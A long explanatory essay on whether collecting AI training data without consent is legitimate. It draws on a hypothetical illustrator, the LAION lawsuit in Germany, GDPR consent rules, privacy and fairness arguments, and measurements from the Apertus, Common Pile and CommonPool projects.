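# Consent, trust and the legitimacy of collecting AI training data

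## What consent, trust and legitimacy mean for training data

Training data is the text, images, sound and recorded conversation that developers use to build AI models. Chatbots and image generators depend on very large amounts of it, much of it from the public web. The people who made this material did so for other reasons, often years before such systems existed, and developers mostly did not ask their permission.

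Collecting AI training data without consent raises two questions. The first is whether the lack of consent makes the practice illegitimate. The second is whether people who think it does trust AI developers less, which matters because managing the risks of AI depends partly on the public believing what developers and regulators tell them. Consent, legitimacy and trust each have several meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them.

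### From a web page to a model

An illustrator might draw a heron in ink and post it on her portfolio site with the caption "grey heron standing in reeds". A Hamburg court described fairly precisely what can happen to such a picture in a case about LAION, a German non-profit association that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs.

A crawler, a program that automatically visits and copies web pages, reaches the portfolio. The site may have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers may visit, but the crawler's operator decides whether to obey it. The heron picture's web address and caption then become one entry in a huge collection of similar ones.

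The dataset builder comes next. LAION, for example, started from an existing collection of image addresses and captions, roughly a random sample of the images on the web. Its software downloaded each image and dropped the pair if the caption didn't match the picture. LAION kept the address and caption of the rest. The heron image would appear in such a dataset as a single line containing a link and a five-word caption.

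A developer, usually a different organisation, takes the list and downloads the pictures again from their addresses. To train a typical image generator, the developer's software adds random noise to the heron picture, has the model guess the noise using the caption, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the next guess slightly better. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. The model still works if the developer then deletes every downloaded file. Nobody can identify which weights belong to the heron picture, although models do sometimes reproduce a training picture closely.

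By this point two organisations have copied the picture and a third has copied the page around it. The illustrator has had no dealings with any of them.

She is a contributor, which means anyone whose writing, images, posts, conversations or personal details end up in training data, whether or not they know it. The heron's route passes several kinds:

- the author, here the illustrator herself;
- the site owner, perhaps a portfolio host or a picture agency, whose own text goes into the crawl and who decides what crawlers may fetch;
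- the platform user, such as a fan who reposts the heron on a forum, or anyone who comments underneath;
- the chatbot user, say a client who pastes the picture into a chatbot and asks for help with a commission, in a conversation that the provider may later use for training;
- the donor, who deliberately hands over data for a stated purpose, as the illustrator would if she gave a university project a folder of sketches.

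One person can be all of these in the same week. Only as a donor can she be sure that somebody asked.

### What consent would require

Consent is one person's agreement to another's doing something, under a particular description of that action. Most of the theory developed in medicine, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that the agreement must be informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of deciding. Without it, a substantial intervention is impermissible, even if doctors recommend it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and lets people withdraw it at any time. Together these traditions supply the four usual conditions for consent: informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. The GDPR does not always require consent, which is only one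 of six grounds on which it allows the use of personal data.

To give informed consent, the illustrator would first have to know that someone wanted the heron. Under *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), issued by the EU's privacy regulators as the European Data Protection Board, she would need to know at least who wants the data, for what purpose, what kind of data it is, and that she can withdraw her consent. Scraping, the automated collection of web content, gives no notice at all, as Pistilli and Trevelin point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025). They go further and argue that consent to generative AI could not be fully informed even with notice, because nobody can foresee what the model will produce. Their example is a voice actor who agrees to audiobook narration, after which the same model could produce hate speech or political endorsements in a voice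 like the actor's.

How far that argument applies depends on how strictly "informed" is read. The Board's list does not include a forecast of individual outputs. Medical ethicists disagree about whether a patient must actually understand the explanation or only have a fair chance to. On the less strict reading, it might be enough for a company to say clearly that it wants to use the heron to train a commercial image generator, which may then produce pictures in a similar style. That would not be enough on Pistilli and Trevelin's reading.

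Current practice falls short of both. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. One, a paid content moderator, had not realised that her work was training an AI system. A volunteer moderator did know, and called herself "a reluctant participant", but thought most of her fellow moderators were not thinking about it. Twelve interviews with people recruited partly through research and advocacy channels cannot show how common this lack of awareness is. If anything, these people were better placed to know than the average forum user.

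Consent is voluntary only if a person can refuse without losing anything important. The Board presumes that consent is not freely given when a company bundles it into non-negotiable terms of service. The volunteer moderator saw two options, leaving her community or resigning herself to the use of her data. The illustrator's equivalent of leaving is to take her portfolio offline and lose the commissions it brings. A voluntary arrangement would let her refuse training and keep her site or social media account exactly as it is. Paying her would not make her consent involuntary, because the Board permits incentives. In its example, a shopper who withdraws consent loses personalised discounts but keeps the general ones, and so suffers no detriment.

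Consent is specific when it is given separately for each stated purpose. The Board holds that a cable network with permission to use viewing habits for film suggestions needs fresh permission before letting third parties use them for advertising. India's data protection act works similarly. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), model training counts under the act as a new purpose and needs fresh consent unless a statutory exception applies. But "training" may itself be too broad a purpose. The illustrator might let researchers use the heron to train a program that identifies birds, but refuse its use in a generator that sells imitations of her style. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, argue that a single yes or no cannot express such conditions. They propose that when a user requests an output,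 software should compare what the user intends with what the rights holder has allowed. This makes consent far more specific about use, but the check comes too late to serve as consent to the copying and training that have already happened.

Revocability is the hardest of the four to reconcile with how models work. The Board expects consent to be reversible, and the GDPR requires withdrawal to be as easy as giving it. Deleting the heron's line from a dataset is easy, but developers keep any copies they have already downloaded, and finished models do not change. Pistilli and Trevelin describe one technical response, machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. One such method, SISA, splits the training data into separate portions, so that a deletion means retraining one part of the system instead of all of it. They judge such methods costly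 at scale, and no method retrieves pictures that users have already generated and shared. France's data protection authority has recommended periodic retraining where that is not disproportionate. A more modest kind of revocability could keep a withdrawn picture out of the next model while the current one remains in service. The GDPR leaves some room for this, since withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but that does not in itself permit the company to go on using the data.

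An opt-in rule lets a developer use data only if the contributor says yes, while an opt-out rule lets the developer use it unless she says no. The GDPR requires consent to be unambiguous, and the Board does not accept silence, pre-ticked boxes or continued use of a service as consent. So an illustrator who never objects under an opt-out rule has not consented in the GDPR's sense. At most she has had a chance to refuse, and people disagree about how much that chance matters.

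### Legal, justified, accepted

One lawsuit shows how widely legality, justification and public acceptance can differ. In April 2023 the stock photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his pictures in one of LAION's datasets and asked LAION to remove them. According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), LAION replied that it held only links to publicly available images. Kneschke sued over a photograph that LAION had downloaded from a picture agency's website, whose terms of use forbade automated downloading.

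He lost in Hamburg's regional court in 2024 and again on appeal. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025), the appeal judges found that copyright exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of works) and for scientific research covered the copying. The agency's refusal did not count because it was in ordinary language, and German law requires a machine-readable form. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of its ruling.

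LAION's copying is lawful for now. That could change on 17 December without LAION having done anything different, because legality depends on the rules in force and on how courts read them.

Normative legitimacy, by contrast, is whether a practice is in fact justified to those it affects. Someone who thinks a plainly worded refusal deserves respect in any file format can accept the appeal judgment and still think LAION should not have copied the photograph. Others may think that the copying was justified because free research datasets are a public good, and that it would have been justified even if the court had ruled against LAION.

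Perceived legitimacy is whether people believe a practice is justified, and surveys and experiments can measure it. Kneschke plainly did not believe the copying was justified. If a poll found that most Germans saw nothing wrong with it, the copying would be both lawful and widely accepted. It would still be unjustified if the plainly worded refusal should have counted.

Political theorists drew this distinction for governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the sense that concerns belief to the sociologist Max Weber, who wanted to explain why people obey. It also describes David Beetham's objection that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", not simply when people believe in it. By that standard, a poll showing approval of AI training would not be enough to show that it is legitimate. A respondent who has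 never heard of crawlers may say that training is fine while firmly believing that people should ask before taking, a principle the practice violates. The analogy with governments is limited, since LAION issues no commands, but it holds in that one party decides something for a very large number of people who have had no say in it.

Consent and legitimacy also differ. John Locke, the philosopher most associated with government by consent, did not think that consent could legitimate a ruler who broke natural law. European regulators similarly hold that a person's agreement does not legitimise data collection that is unnecessary and fundamentally unfair. Few people dispute, then, that consent can be insufficient for legitimacy, but there is still disagreement over whether it is necessary.

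### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is willingness to rely on someone, and trustworthiness is deserving that trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes the first as an attitude and the second as a property, so either can exist without the other. Most philosophers add that trust is more than reliance, because trust can be betrayed, whereas someone who relies on an alarm clock that breaks is only disappointed. Trust is also usually limited to some task. The illustrator may trust a company to build an image generator that works but not to honour her refusal. A survey that asks only whether people "trust AI companies" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of trust.

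Trusting means accepting a risk, so more trust is not always better. People gain by relying on a trustworthy developer, but the more they rely on an untrustworthy one, the more exposed they are. An advertising campaign that raised public trust in a developer without changing what the developer did could leave people worse off. Distrust can be accurate, and it can also be useful, because people who doubt a company's assurances have a reason to want inspections, which reduce how much anyone has to take on trust. Whether a fall in trust is bad for safety depends on whether the trust was deserved and whether it was safety-relevant, meaning that it affects how well AI risks are managed, as belief in a developer's safety claims does.

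### Four claims

Critics of unconsented data collection often move from the illustrator's heron to the safety of AI in one breath. The argument contains four separate claims:

1. Taking people's data for training without their consent is wrong, or at least needs special justification.
2. The public sees the practice as illegitimate.
3. Seeing it as illegitimate lowers people's trust in AI developers.
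4. Lower trust in developers harms safety.

Claims 3 and 4 are about the effects of a belief or a loss of trust, so either could be true even if that belief or loss of trust is rare. Any one of the four claims can be false while the other three are true.

Even if the collection is justified, because the benefits are large and the illustrator loses nothing she had a claim to, people could still mistakenly believe that developers robbed her. They could then trust developers less and, as a result, become harder to protect from AI risks.

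The collection could also be wrong even if most people have never heard of it or do not mind, and the wrong to the illustrator would be just as great. Claim 3 could still be true of the minority who object, and a loss of trust, whether among them or from some other cause, could still harm safety.

The third claim fails if people condemn the practice but their trust in developers doesn't change, because that trust depends on other things, such as whether the products work or how they affect jobs. Many shoppers disapprove of how a retailer treats its suppliers but still rely on its food. A different kind of scandal could still destroy trust and harm safety.

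Even if developers wrong the illustrator, and the public resents it and trusts them less, safety might not suffer. For example, a suspicious public might press its government for independent testing of AI models, and get it.

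## Whether taking data without consent is wrong

The first of the four claims is that using people's material to train AI without their consent is wrong, or at least needs special justification. Even the weaker version puts the burden of justification on developers, so a company that trained on the illustrator's heron would owe her a reason. People who defend the claim usually appeal to control over one's own work, to privacy or to fairness. These arguments need separate replies, because a good reply to one can leave the others unanswered.

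### Control over one's own work

The argument from control runs as follows:

1. A person who makes something has a claim to decide how others use it.
2. Training a model on a work is a use of that work.
3. Using something that another person has a claim over requires her permission or a special justification.
4. So training on a work without permission requires a special justification.

The classic defence of the first premise is Locke's. He thought that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. This fits a drawing better than a field, because the illustrator did not reduce the number of herons available to others.

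The usual reply is that she made her drawing of the heron public. Art students learn from such pictures without asking, and she presumably learned to draw birds by studying other people's. On this view the first premise is too broad, because she controls copies of her drawing but has no claim over what others learn from it, and training is a kind of learning.

This is a good reply, but letting people look at a picture does not permit everything that looking makes possible, just as a café that lets anyone sit down has not agreed to host a film crew. What the illustrator allowed by posting depends partly on what she could reasonably expect, and someone who posted a drawing of a heron in 2012 could not have expected image generators.

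Much depends, then, on whether the illustrator objects to the copying or to the learning itself, because developers can limit copying while still training on her work. Swiss public universities took this approach with Apertus, a family of language models released in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Goldfish" method used in training, which leaves out a small share of the text whenever the software corrects the model's guesses, so that the model never practises reciting a passage in full. The developers tested the method by planting passages from old books in the training data, and it suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages that the model had been trained on 128 times. If the wrong lies in a model reproducing her work, developers can go a long way towards avoiding it without asking anyone, but the method does nothing for her if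 she objects to the use itself.

The reply is weaker if she has expressly refused, because a refusal cancels whatever she implied by posting. A defender of training can still answer that authors cannot forbid readers to learn from a published book. But that defence depends entirely on training being like a student's learning, and a model can produce thousands of heron pictures a day for other people's customers, which few students can do. The argument from control therefore supports a duty to obey refusals more strongly than a duty to ask everyone first.

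### Information that leaves its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it, which she calls contextual integrity. Each movement has a sender, a recipient, a person the information is about, a type of information, and terms on which it passes. A patient expects her doctor to send test results to a specialist, but if he sent them to her employer, he would break the norms of medicine.

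Suppose the illustrator describes an injury to her drawing hand on a forum for people with the same condition. The forum's norms, even if unwritten, are that patients read each other's posts to help and be helped. A crawler that copies her post into a commercial chatbot's training data changes who receives it, for what purpose and on what terms. If breaking a setting's norms wrongs the person concerned, the copying needs a justification.

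Under this theory, a post is not free for every use just because it is public. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites to build a facial recognition tool that police forces came to use widely. Anyone could have looked at those pictures, but few of the people who posted them expected to end up in a police search.

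A better reply accepts Nissenbaum's theory, which allows that a new flow of information can improve on custom if it serves the purposes of the setting. A chatbot that gives sound advice about hand injuries arguably serves the forum's purpose. A language model also mostly learns patterns common to many posts, whereas Clearview's tool is designed solely to identify individuals.

How well this works depends on what a model keeps about particular people and how carefully developers clean the data. The Apertus team's software replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. A forum post that named the illustrator and described her injury would contain none of these. Companies can also infer a great deal from many trivial items, so it helps little to say that no single item matters. In a story that Pistilli and Trevelin retell, the American retailer Target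 used software to predict pregnancies from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products, and sent baby advertisements to a teenager whose father did not yet know she was pregnant.

The privacy argument applies to forum posts, family photographs and chatbot conversations, but hardly to an encyclopaedia article or a drawing of a heron. It also makes consent less central than it first appears, because consent is only one of the terms on which information may be shared. Sharing can be appropriate without it, as when a doctor writes to a specialist about a patient.

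### Profit from unpaid work

The argument from fairness is that developers profit from contributors' work without paying them, and their products then compete with those same contributors. If it is unfair to profit from people's work while giving them nothing and leaving them worse off, then the way companies now train models is unfair. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a healthcare system trained on the records of public hospitals in poorer areas and then sold to private clinics in richer ones, so the hospitals' patients bear the privacy risk while the clinics' patients get the better care. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) cites estimates that paying the people who wrote training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

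Developers can reply that no single work matters much, and there is some evidence for this. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained two small language models on the same web text, but removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers for one of them. The average score on ten general tests was 42.8 per cent with those sites and 42.6 per cent without them. If leaving out more than a thousand publishers lowers the score by only 0.2 percentage points, leaving out the illustrator's work would make almost no difference.

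But the same reasoning applies to every contributor, which would mean that nobody contributed anything to a model that could not exist without them. Tiny shares are a reason for tiny payments, or for one collective payment. Fan and colleagues' own explanation of the result also weakens the reply. They think the model recovered the missing news from other sites that had republished it. If so, the test measured how easily a copy can be replaced, not how much the reporting was worth.

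An image generator would take work from the illustrator even if its developer had never used her heron, because it would have learned enough from millions of other pictures. Refusing would protect her income only if most illustrators refused too, and agreeing would not make the deal fair if she had no power to negotiate. Fairness seems to require sharing the gains, which a developer could do without asking for consent, for example through a levy. A developer could also ask everyone for consent and still share nothing. Pistilli and Trevelin mention a health data company that pays patients who opt in, but note that such schemes have not scaled to the largest training sets, where nobody can isolate what one person added.

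The remaining reply is that the public benefits. This has real force for a free research dataset or for Apertus, which anyone may download, and some force for commercial products that people find useful. But public benefit alone does not usually justify taking something without consent. A city that needs land for a railway can force an owner to sell only if it shows that it needs the land, pays for it and acts under a law passed with proper authority. For training data, the similar questions are whether developers could have managed without the material and who was entitled to decide.

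### What consent could not do

Some critics of current practice doubt that consent would fix it. Pistilli and Trevelin worry that nobody can foresee a model's outputs, including how they might affect the person's own later choices. Someone who agrees to share her financial history may help to build the system that later rates her a bad risk and refuses her a loan. Models also change hands, and a company that adapts someone else's model often has no access to the original data, so it could not find the contributors to ask them again.

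One answer is to expect less of consent. Pistilli and Trevelin themselves point to the work of Catherine Flick, who follows Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill in treating informed consent as the waiver of particular expectations. On that account, the illustrator must know she is giving up the expectation that nobody will train an image generator on her heron, but she need not foresee every picture it produces. People often make open-ended grants like this, as when a photographer releases pictures for any use. But the voice actor who agreed to audiobook narration has not waived his objection to hate speech in his voice, so whoever produces it would need a separate justification.

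The legal scholar Daniel Solove raises a different problem, the burden on the person who has to choose. He calls the usual system of notices and choices "privacy self-management". As Pistilli and Trevelin summarise him, people must weigh distant, cumulative harms against an immediate benefit each time they hand over data, although many of the harms appear only when companies combine data from several sources, and some fall on society at large. People who face such requests from thousands of services stop reading them. Seeking consent for training data would add an enormous number of requests. Even the Common Pile, the openly licensed collection that Kandpal and colleagues built, holds about 234 million documents after filtering. A site's terms of service cannot replace these requests either. Ajmani and colleagues cite earlier research that found such terms too broad to produce real consent.

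Solove's point is a strong reason not to treat a click as proof of agreement, but a much weaker reason not to ask. Someone who ignores every request stays out of the training data and loses nothing under an opt-in rule, but is included under an opt-out rule. If people cannot manage their own privacy, that is a bigger problem for opt-out rules, which rely most on their doing so. AI companies generally offer website owners an opt-out.

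The third difficulty is withdrawal, and it arises even before training. Fan and colleagues removed every site that refused AI crawlers from a large web corpus, then searched the rest for passages of 50 consecutive words that matched *New York Times* articles. The share of documents containing such a passage fell from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained, much of it in republished articles. A newspaper or an illustrator can therefore refuse crawlers on their own site and still have their work used in training because others have reposted it. For models already trained, France's data protection authority recommends periodic retraining, which would ideally follow within two months of a request, but Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that retraining so often would be proportionate, particularly for open models not backed by a business.

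Consent still has value. People can validly agree to something they cannot undo if they know it is permanent, as authors do when they publish a book. If anything, the difficulty of removing data after training is a reason to ask beforehand, when a refusal can still have its full effect.

### Deciding together instead of one by one

If consent alone cannot settle whether taking data is legitimate, democratic lawmaking might. Nobody consents individually to income tax, yet most people think a tax can be legitimate when elected lawmakers set it after open debate, it applies to everyone alike, voters can remove the lawmakers, and courts protect basic rights. The same could hold for training data. What a model learns depends on the work of millions, and its effects reach people who never contributed. Developers who ask nobody decide for everyone, but asking each person separately still leaves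 larger questions open, such as whether the products should exist and who should be paid. A law could settle those questions together. On this view, a statute that permitted training could make the use of the heron legitimate over the illustrator's objection, and a statute that forbade it could make the use illegitimate even if she agreed.

The proposal deals with Solove's burden and with harms to society better than individual consent does, and lawmakers could attach conditions such as payment. But crawlers collect data from people outside the electorate that would authorise them. Apertus, for example, learned from text in 1,811 languages, and Swiss voters choose only Swiss lawmakers. There are also things that a majority may not do. It may tax the illustrator, but most people would deny that it may publish her medical notes, and if control over one's work or private information is a right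 of that kind, a vote cannot override it. Authorisation also requires an actual decision, so a parliament that never considered AI training has not approved it merely by failing to forbid it.

Ajmani and colleagues argue that participation cannot replace consent. They adapt the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein's ladder, which ranks forms of citizen participation by how much power they give citizens. In their version, people must first be informed, then consent, and only then can they have agency, the capacity to shape what comes of their participation. This seems too strict as a general rule, since citizens shape tax law without having individually consented to pay taxes. It is more plausible for private information, where a say in the general policy does little to make up for losing control of one's own story.

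Apertus is a small example of public involvement and its limits. Its developers wrote a charter of eleven principles for the chatbot's behaviour and surveyed 163 Swiss residents, of whom about 88 per cent passed an attention check. On average, 97 per cent of those who took a side agreed with each principle. The questions covered matters such as accuracy and preventing harm, but not whose writing should be used to train the model. Such a sample could not authorise anything anyway, though larger or more representative bodies, including assemblies of contributors, might.

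### Whether developers could have managed with less

The public-benefit defence depends on whether developers need to take data without consent. They can argue that models need more text than developers could get by asking. No one has tried asking every author on the web, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But a developer who can't ask every author can still take much less than everything, and since 2025 several teams have measured the effects of doing so.

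The Apertus team applied websites' refusals retroactively. Most web datasets combine crawls from many years, and those that respect robots.txt at all usually apply the version in force on the day of the crawl. The team instead took the million English and the million non-English web domains that supplied the most text, and fetched the robots.txt file of each one still reachable in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted that domain's content from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the rest. They treated text from sites without a robots.txt file as usable. This is still an opt-out rule, so the data still includes text by people who have never heard of robots.txt.

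Fan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus, ran a controlled test of how obeying such refusals affects a model's performance. They trained two models with 1.5 billion weights each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), one on the full corpus and one without the sites whose owners had refused. The model trained without those sites averaged 42.8 per cent on the ten tests, and the other averaged 42.5. The small lead comes from a single test, and on the other nine the model trained without those sites trails by about 0.3 points, so the fair reading is that there was no difference.

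The model trained without the sites that refuse did worse on facts from tables and lists and on questions designed to mislead it. In a separate experiment, the researchers continued training a model that had already learned from 1.6 trillion tokens, this time including the medical sites that refuse. Its score on a test of biomedical research questions rose from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent. These are small models, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the losses grow with model size or with the number of sites that refuse.

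Kandpal and colleagues went further and used only text in the public domain or under an open licence, meaning one that lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. They excluded licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions. Their dataset, the Common Pile, draws on 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, wikis and computer code. Much of the work was checking licences, because people often repost others' work under a licence they had no right to grant. The team dropped sources whose labels it could not trust. Its software searched 52 web crawls for Creative Commons marks, and team members then inspected the thousand largest sites by hand. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels whose owners had released original videos under an open licence, and transcribed over 470,000 hours of speech.

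The result is about eight terabytes of raw text, or 1.8 after cleaning. The team's figures imply four bytes per token, so the cleaned text is roughly 460 billion tokens. The team repeated many sources six times to reach one trillion. It trained versions of its model Comma, which has 7 billion weights, on one and two trillion tokens. The table compares their scores with those of other models with downloadable weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

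| Model | Test | Score (%) | Models for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, before chat training | Language understanding, average of 6 tests | 67.5 | Llama 3.1 70B: 67.3; Qwen2.5 72B: 69.8 |
| Apertus 70B, chat version | MMLU | 69.6 | Llama 3.3 70B: 87.5; Qwen2.5 72B: 86.6 |
| Apertus 70B, chat version | Coding and mathematics, average of 6 tests | 54.4 | Llama 3.3 70B: 74.3; Qwen2.5 72B: 74.6 |
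| Comma 7B, 1 trillion tokens | Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | Llama 1 7B: 53.4; Qwen3 8B: 71.3 |
| Comma 7B, 2 trillion tokens | Average of 11 tests | 57.4 | Llama 2 7B: 55.8; Qwen3 8B: 71.3 |

Comma matches Meta's Llama models of 2023, which had the same size and training budget, but falls far behind Qwen3, a leading open model that Alibaba released in 2025. Qwen3 learned from 36 trillion tokens, so that comparison reflects scale as well as licensing. To separate the two effects, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models on 28 billion tokens from different collections. The model trained on their text averaged 40.8 per cent, against 43.7 per cent for the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages. Nearly all the difference came from tests of everyday common sense. The team suggests that the Common Pile contains too few personal blogs, tutorials and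 pages about hobbies and sports. The people who write such pages never thought about licences, and nobody asked them for permission to use their work.

The large gaps for Apertus probably have little to do with the refusals. Its developers point out that most of the rival models had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics and coding, and that Apertus had not yet had this stage. They also gave about 40 per cent of the training text to languages other than English. OLMo 2, a fully open American model less than half the size of Apertus, beat it on MMLU with 77.9 per cent. Before chat training, Apertus matched Llama on language understanding but trailed it by about eight points on factual knowledge.

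Neither project is a clear case of consent. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an author who chose an open licence may never have considered AI training, though most such licences cover uses "now known or hereafter devised". Many also require credit, and researchers still have no reliable way to trace a model's output to its sources. GitHub's terms of service give a user's comments the licence of the project in which they appear, so the Common Pile includes those comments, although their authors may have made no separate choice about licensing them. Court decisions are in the public domain, but the people named in them did not consent. The problem with Apertus is subtler, because the last stage of its training used some answers written by Llama and Qwen models, whose developers have not published their training data. The Common Pile team avoided machine-written text for similar reasons.

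Work in 2026 extended both approaches but did not close the gap. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained only on the Common Pile, which beat other open models of its size but not the larger Comma. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch collection with a stricter rule. It excludes even "share-alike" works, whose licences require adaptations to carry the same terms, on the assumption that a model may count as an adaptation of its training text. The German-English model Soofi S followed a looser standard. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), its makers used mostly data that was openly available, though not necessarily openly licensed, and bought a licence for one corpus that made up 1.3 per cent of the first phase of training.

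Apertus 1.5 handles images and has a reasoning mode, and the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website still advertises the model's respect for opt-outs. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit the model's ability to compete.

Given these results, developers' claim that they need to train on text without consent is stronger for some text than for others. It is weak for text from sites that have refused, at least for general-purpose models and at the level of refusal seen in early 2025. It is a little stronger for medical text. It is much stronger for the writing of the majority, who neither refused nor granted a licence. Without that writing, a developer has the 460 billion tokens of the Common Pile, or a few times that with other languages and less filtering, instead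 of the 15 trillion that Apertus used. But this shows only that the writing is necessary for models of a certain strength. Benchmark results cannot establish whether the world needs models of that strength, or whether the people who supplied the text should have a say in it.

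## Who can consent for whom

Developers can give contributors a say only if they can tell whose consent or refusal counts. On the web this is often unclear, because the person who made a picture may not run the page that shows it, and the person who runs the page may not control the server that stores the file.

### One picture, many parties

Suppose the illustrator's next heron drawing includes a neighbour fishing from the bank, recognisable to anyone who knows him. A birdwatching blog publishes the drawing with her permission and keeps its image files with a cloud company. She does not want anyone to train AI on the drawing. The blogger does not mind, because he hopes chatbots will send him readers. The cloud company cares mostly about the traffic crawlers cause, and a dataset maker wants every captioned picture it can find. The neighbour agreed to sit for a drawing, and nobody has asked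 him about anything else.

Each of them can give permission only for what they have rights over. The blogger can open his own articles to crawlers, but the illustrator's permission to publish her drawing does not entitle him to license it to a developer. The illustrator also cannot waive the neighbour's claims over his own face. Full consent would therefore require agreement from several people. Similarly, if the cloud company blocks a crawler to save bandwidth, its refusal is not evidence of what the illustrator wants. People can consent for others if they have the authority, as an agent has from a client or a parent has in law, but reposting someone's picture does not give them that authority.

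Crawlers look for the wishes of whoever controls a website, usually in its robots.txt file. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports a survey of 203 professional artists, 59 per cent of whom had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers also examined more than 1,100 artists' websites and found that most used hosting services that do not let customers edit the file. Of the few artists who could edit it, fewer than 17 per cent had blocked AI crawlers. The lack of a block on an artist's site is therefore poor evidence that the artist agrees, since it may only reflect the hosting company's default.

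### Refusals that a dataset maker can miss

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measures how many signs of refusal or ownership remain in CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image links with captions drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. People had downloaded CommonPool more than two million times by July 2025.

The researchers counted as refusal any sign that an owner or host restricted use, including terms of service, copyright notices, watermarks and robots.txt files. They worked with the English-language parts of two subsets, which had about 4.8 million and 47.7 million pictures still online.

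| Sign | Pictures examined | Share with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice in the caption | 47.7 million | 0.21% |
| Copyright notice in the picture itself | 47.7 million | 0.08% |
| Copyright entry in the file's hidden data | 47.7 million | 2.28% |
| Any of these notices | 47.7 million | 2.55% |
| Watermark, checked by eye | 955 | 11.1% |
| Host's terms ban scraping | 2.1 million, from the 50 most common hosts | 60% |

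All these pictures were in the published collection despite their notices. Scaled up to all of CommonPool, the copyright notices alone would cover about 122 million English-captioned pictures. The three kinds of notice hardly overlap, so a developer who checked only captions would miss more than nine-tenths of the notices.

Watermarks are more common but harder for software to find. When one detector flagged a picture as watermarked, it was right 97 per cent of the time on a standard test but only 43 per cent of the time on pictures from CommonPool, partly because it mistook other text for watermarks. Lee and colleagues also tested the watermark score that LAION publishes with its dataset, using 1,308 random pictures. At the usual threshold, the score missed about half the watermarked pictures, and two in three of the pictures it flagged had no watermark.

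The figure of 60 per cent covers only the 50 most common hosts, which supply about 45 per cent of the English pictures, so it amounts to a little over a quarter of the total. Almost all of those hosts' terms ban scraping in general, and only 3.2 per cent of the pictures came from hosts whose terms also mention AI. More importantly, nearly half the pictures came from companies that store or deliver files for other people's websites, such as Amazon's cloud service, and those companies' terms are weak evidence of what the website owners wanted. The researchers could not trace the pictures to the websites, because CommonPool lists the address of each image file but not of the page where it appeared. They also could not trace who made a picture, so they treated whoever put it on a page as its "data owner" and assumed that person had respected the copyright.

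A copyright notice or a watermark isn't quite a refusal either. A photographer may add one to get credit or attract customers and have no view on training. The study therefore shows that dataset makers ignore many signs that would give a careful person reason to ask permission, but not how many owners would have refused.

Refusals also get lost as CommonPool passes between organisations. Like LAION's dataset, it is a list of links, and the software that users run to download the pictures does not by default identify itself as an AI crawler, so rules that name particular crawlers do not apply to it. Among pictures whose hosts had a rule for OpenAI's crawler, 93 per cent came from hosts that barred it completely. Many hosts also bar Common Crawl. Because Common Crawl respects robots.txt, Lee and colleagues suspect that these hosts refused after the original crawl, but the list still directs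 downloaders to their sites. The researchers recommend that dataset makers publish page addresses and either check for consent themselves or warn users that nobody has.

### When a platform licenses its users' posts

A platform seems to solve the problem, because every user has accepted its terms and a developer needs to deal with only one company. The best-known example is Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums. Before it went public in 2024, it told American regulators that its users' posts were valuable for training language models and that it was "in the early stages of monetizing our user base", as 404 Media reported. Google had agreed to pay a reported $60 million a year, and OpenAI also signed a deal. Users had written a billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), so Google's fee comes to about a third of a cent per item per year.

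In a report required by Californian law, Reddit (2024) set out what users had agreed to. The user agreement that took effect that September covers people outside the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. They keep ownership of what they write, but they give Reddit a royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable licence that it can pass on to others, and they give up any claim to credit. The licence continues after they delete their accounts. One sentence names AI training as an example of what the licence covers. Reddit took that example from a content policy it first published in May 2024, some months after news of the Google deal. Earlier users had accepted only a general licence, which Reddit evidently read as covering training.

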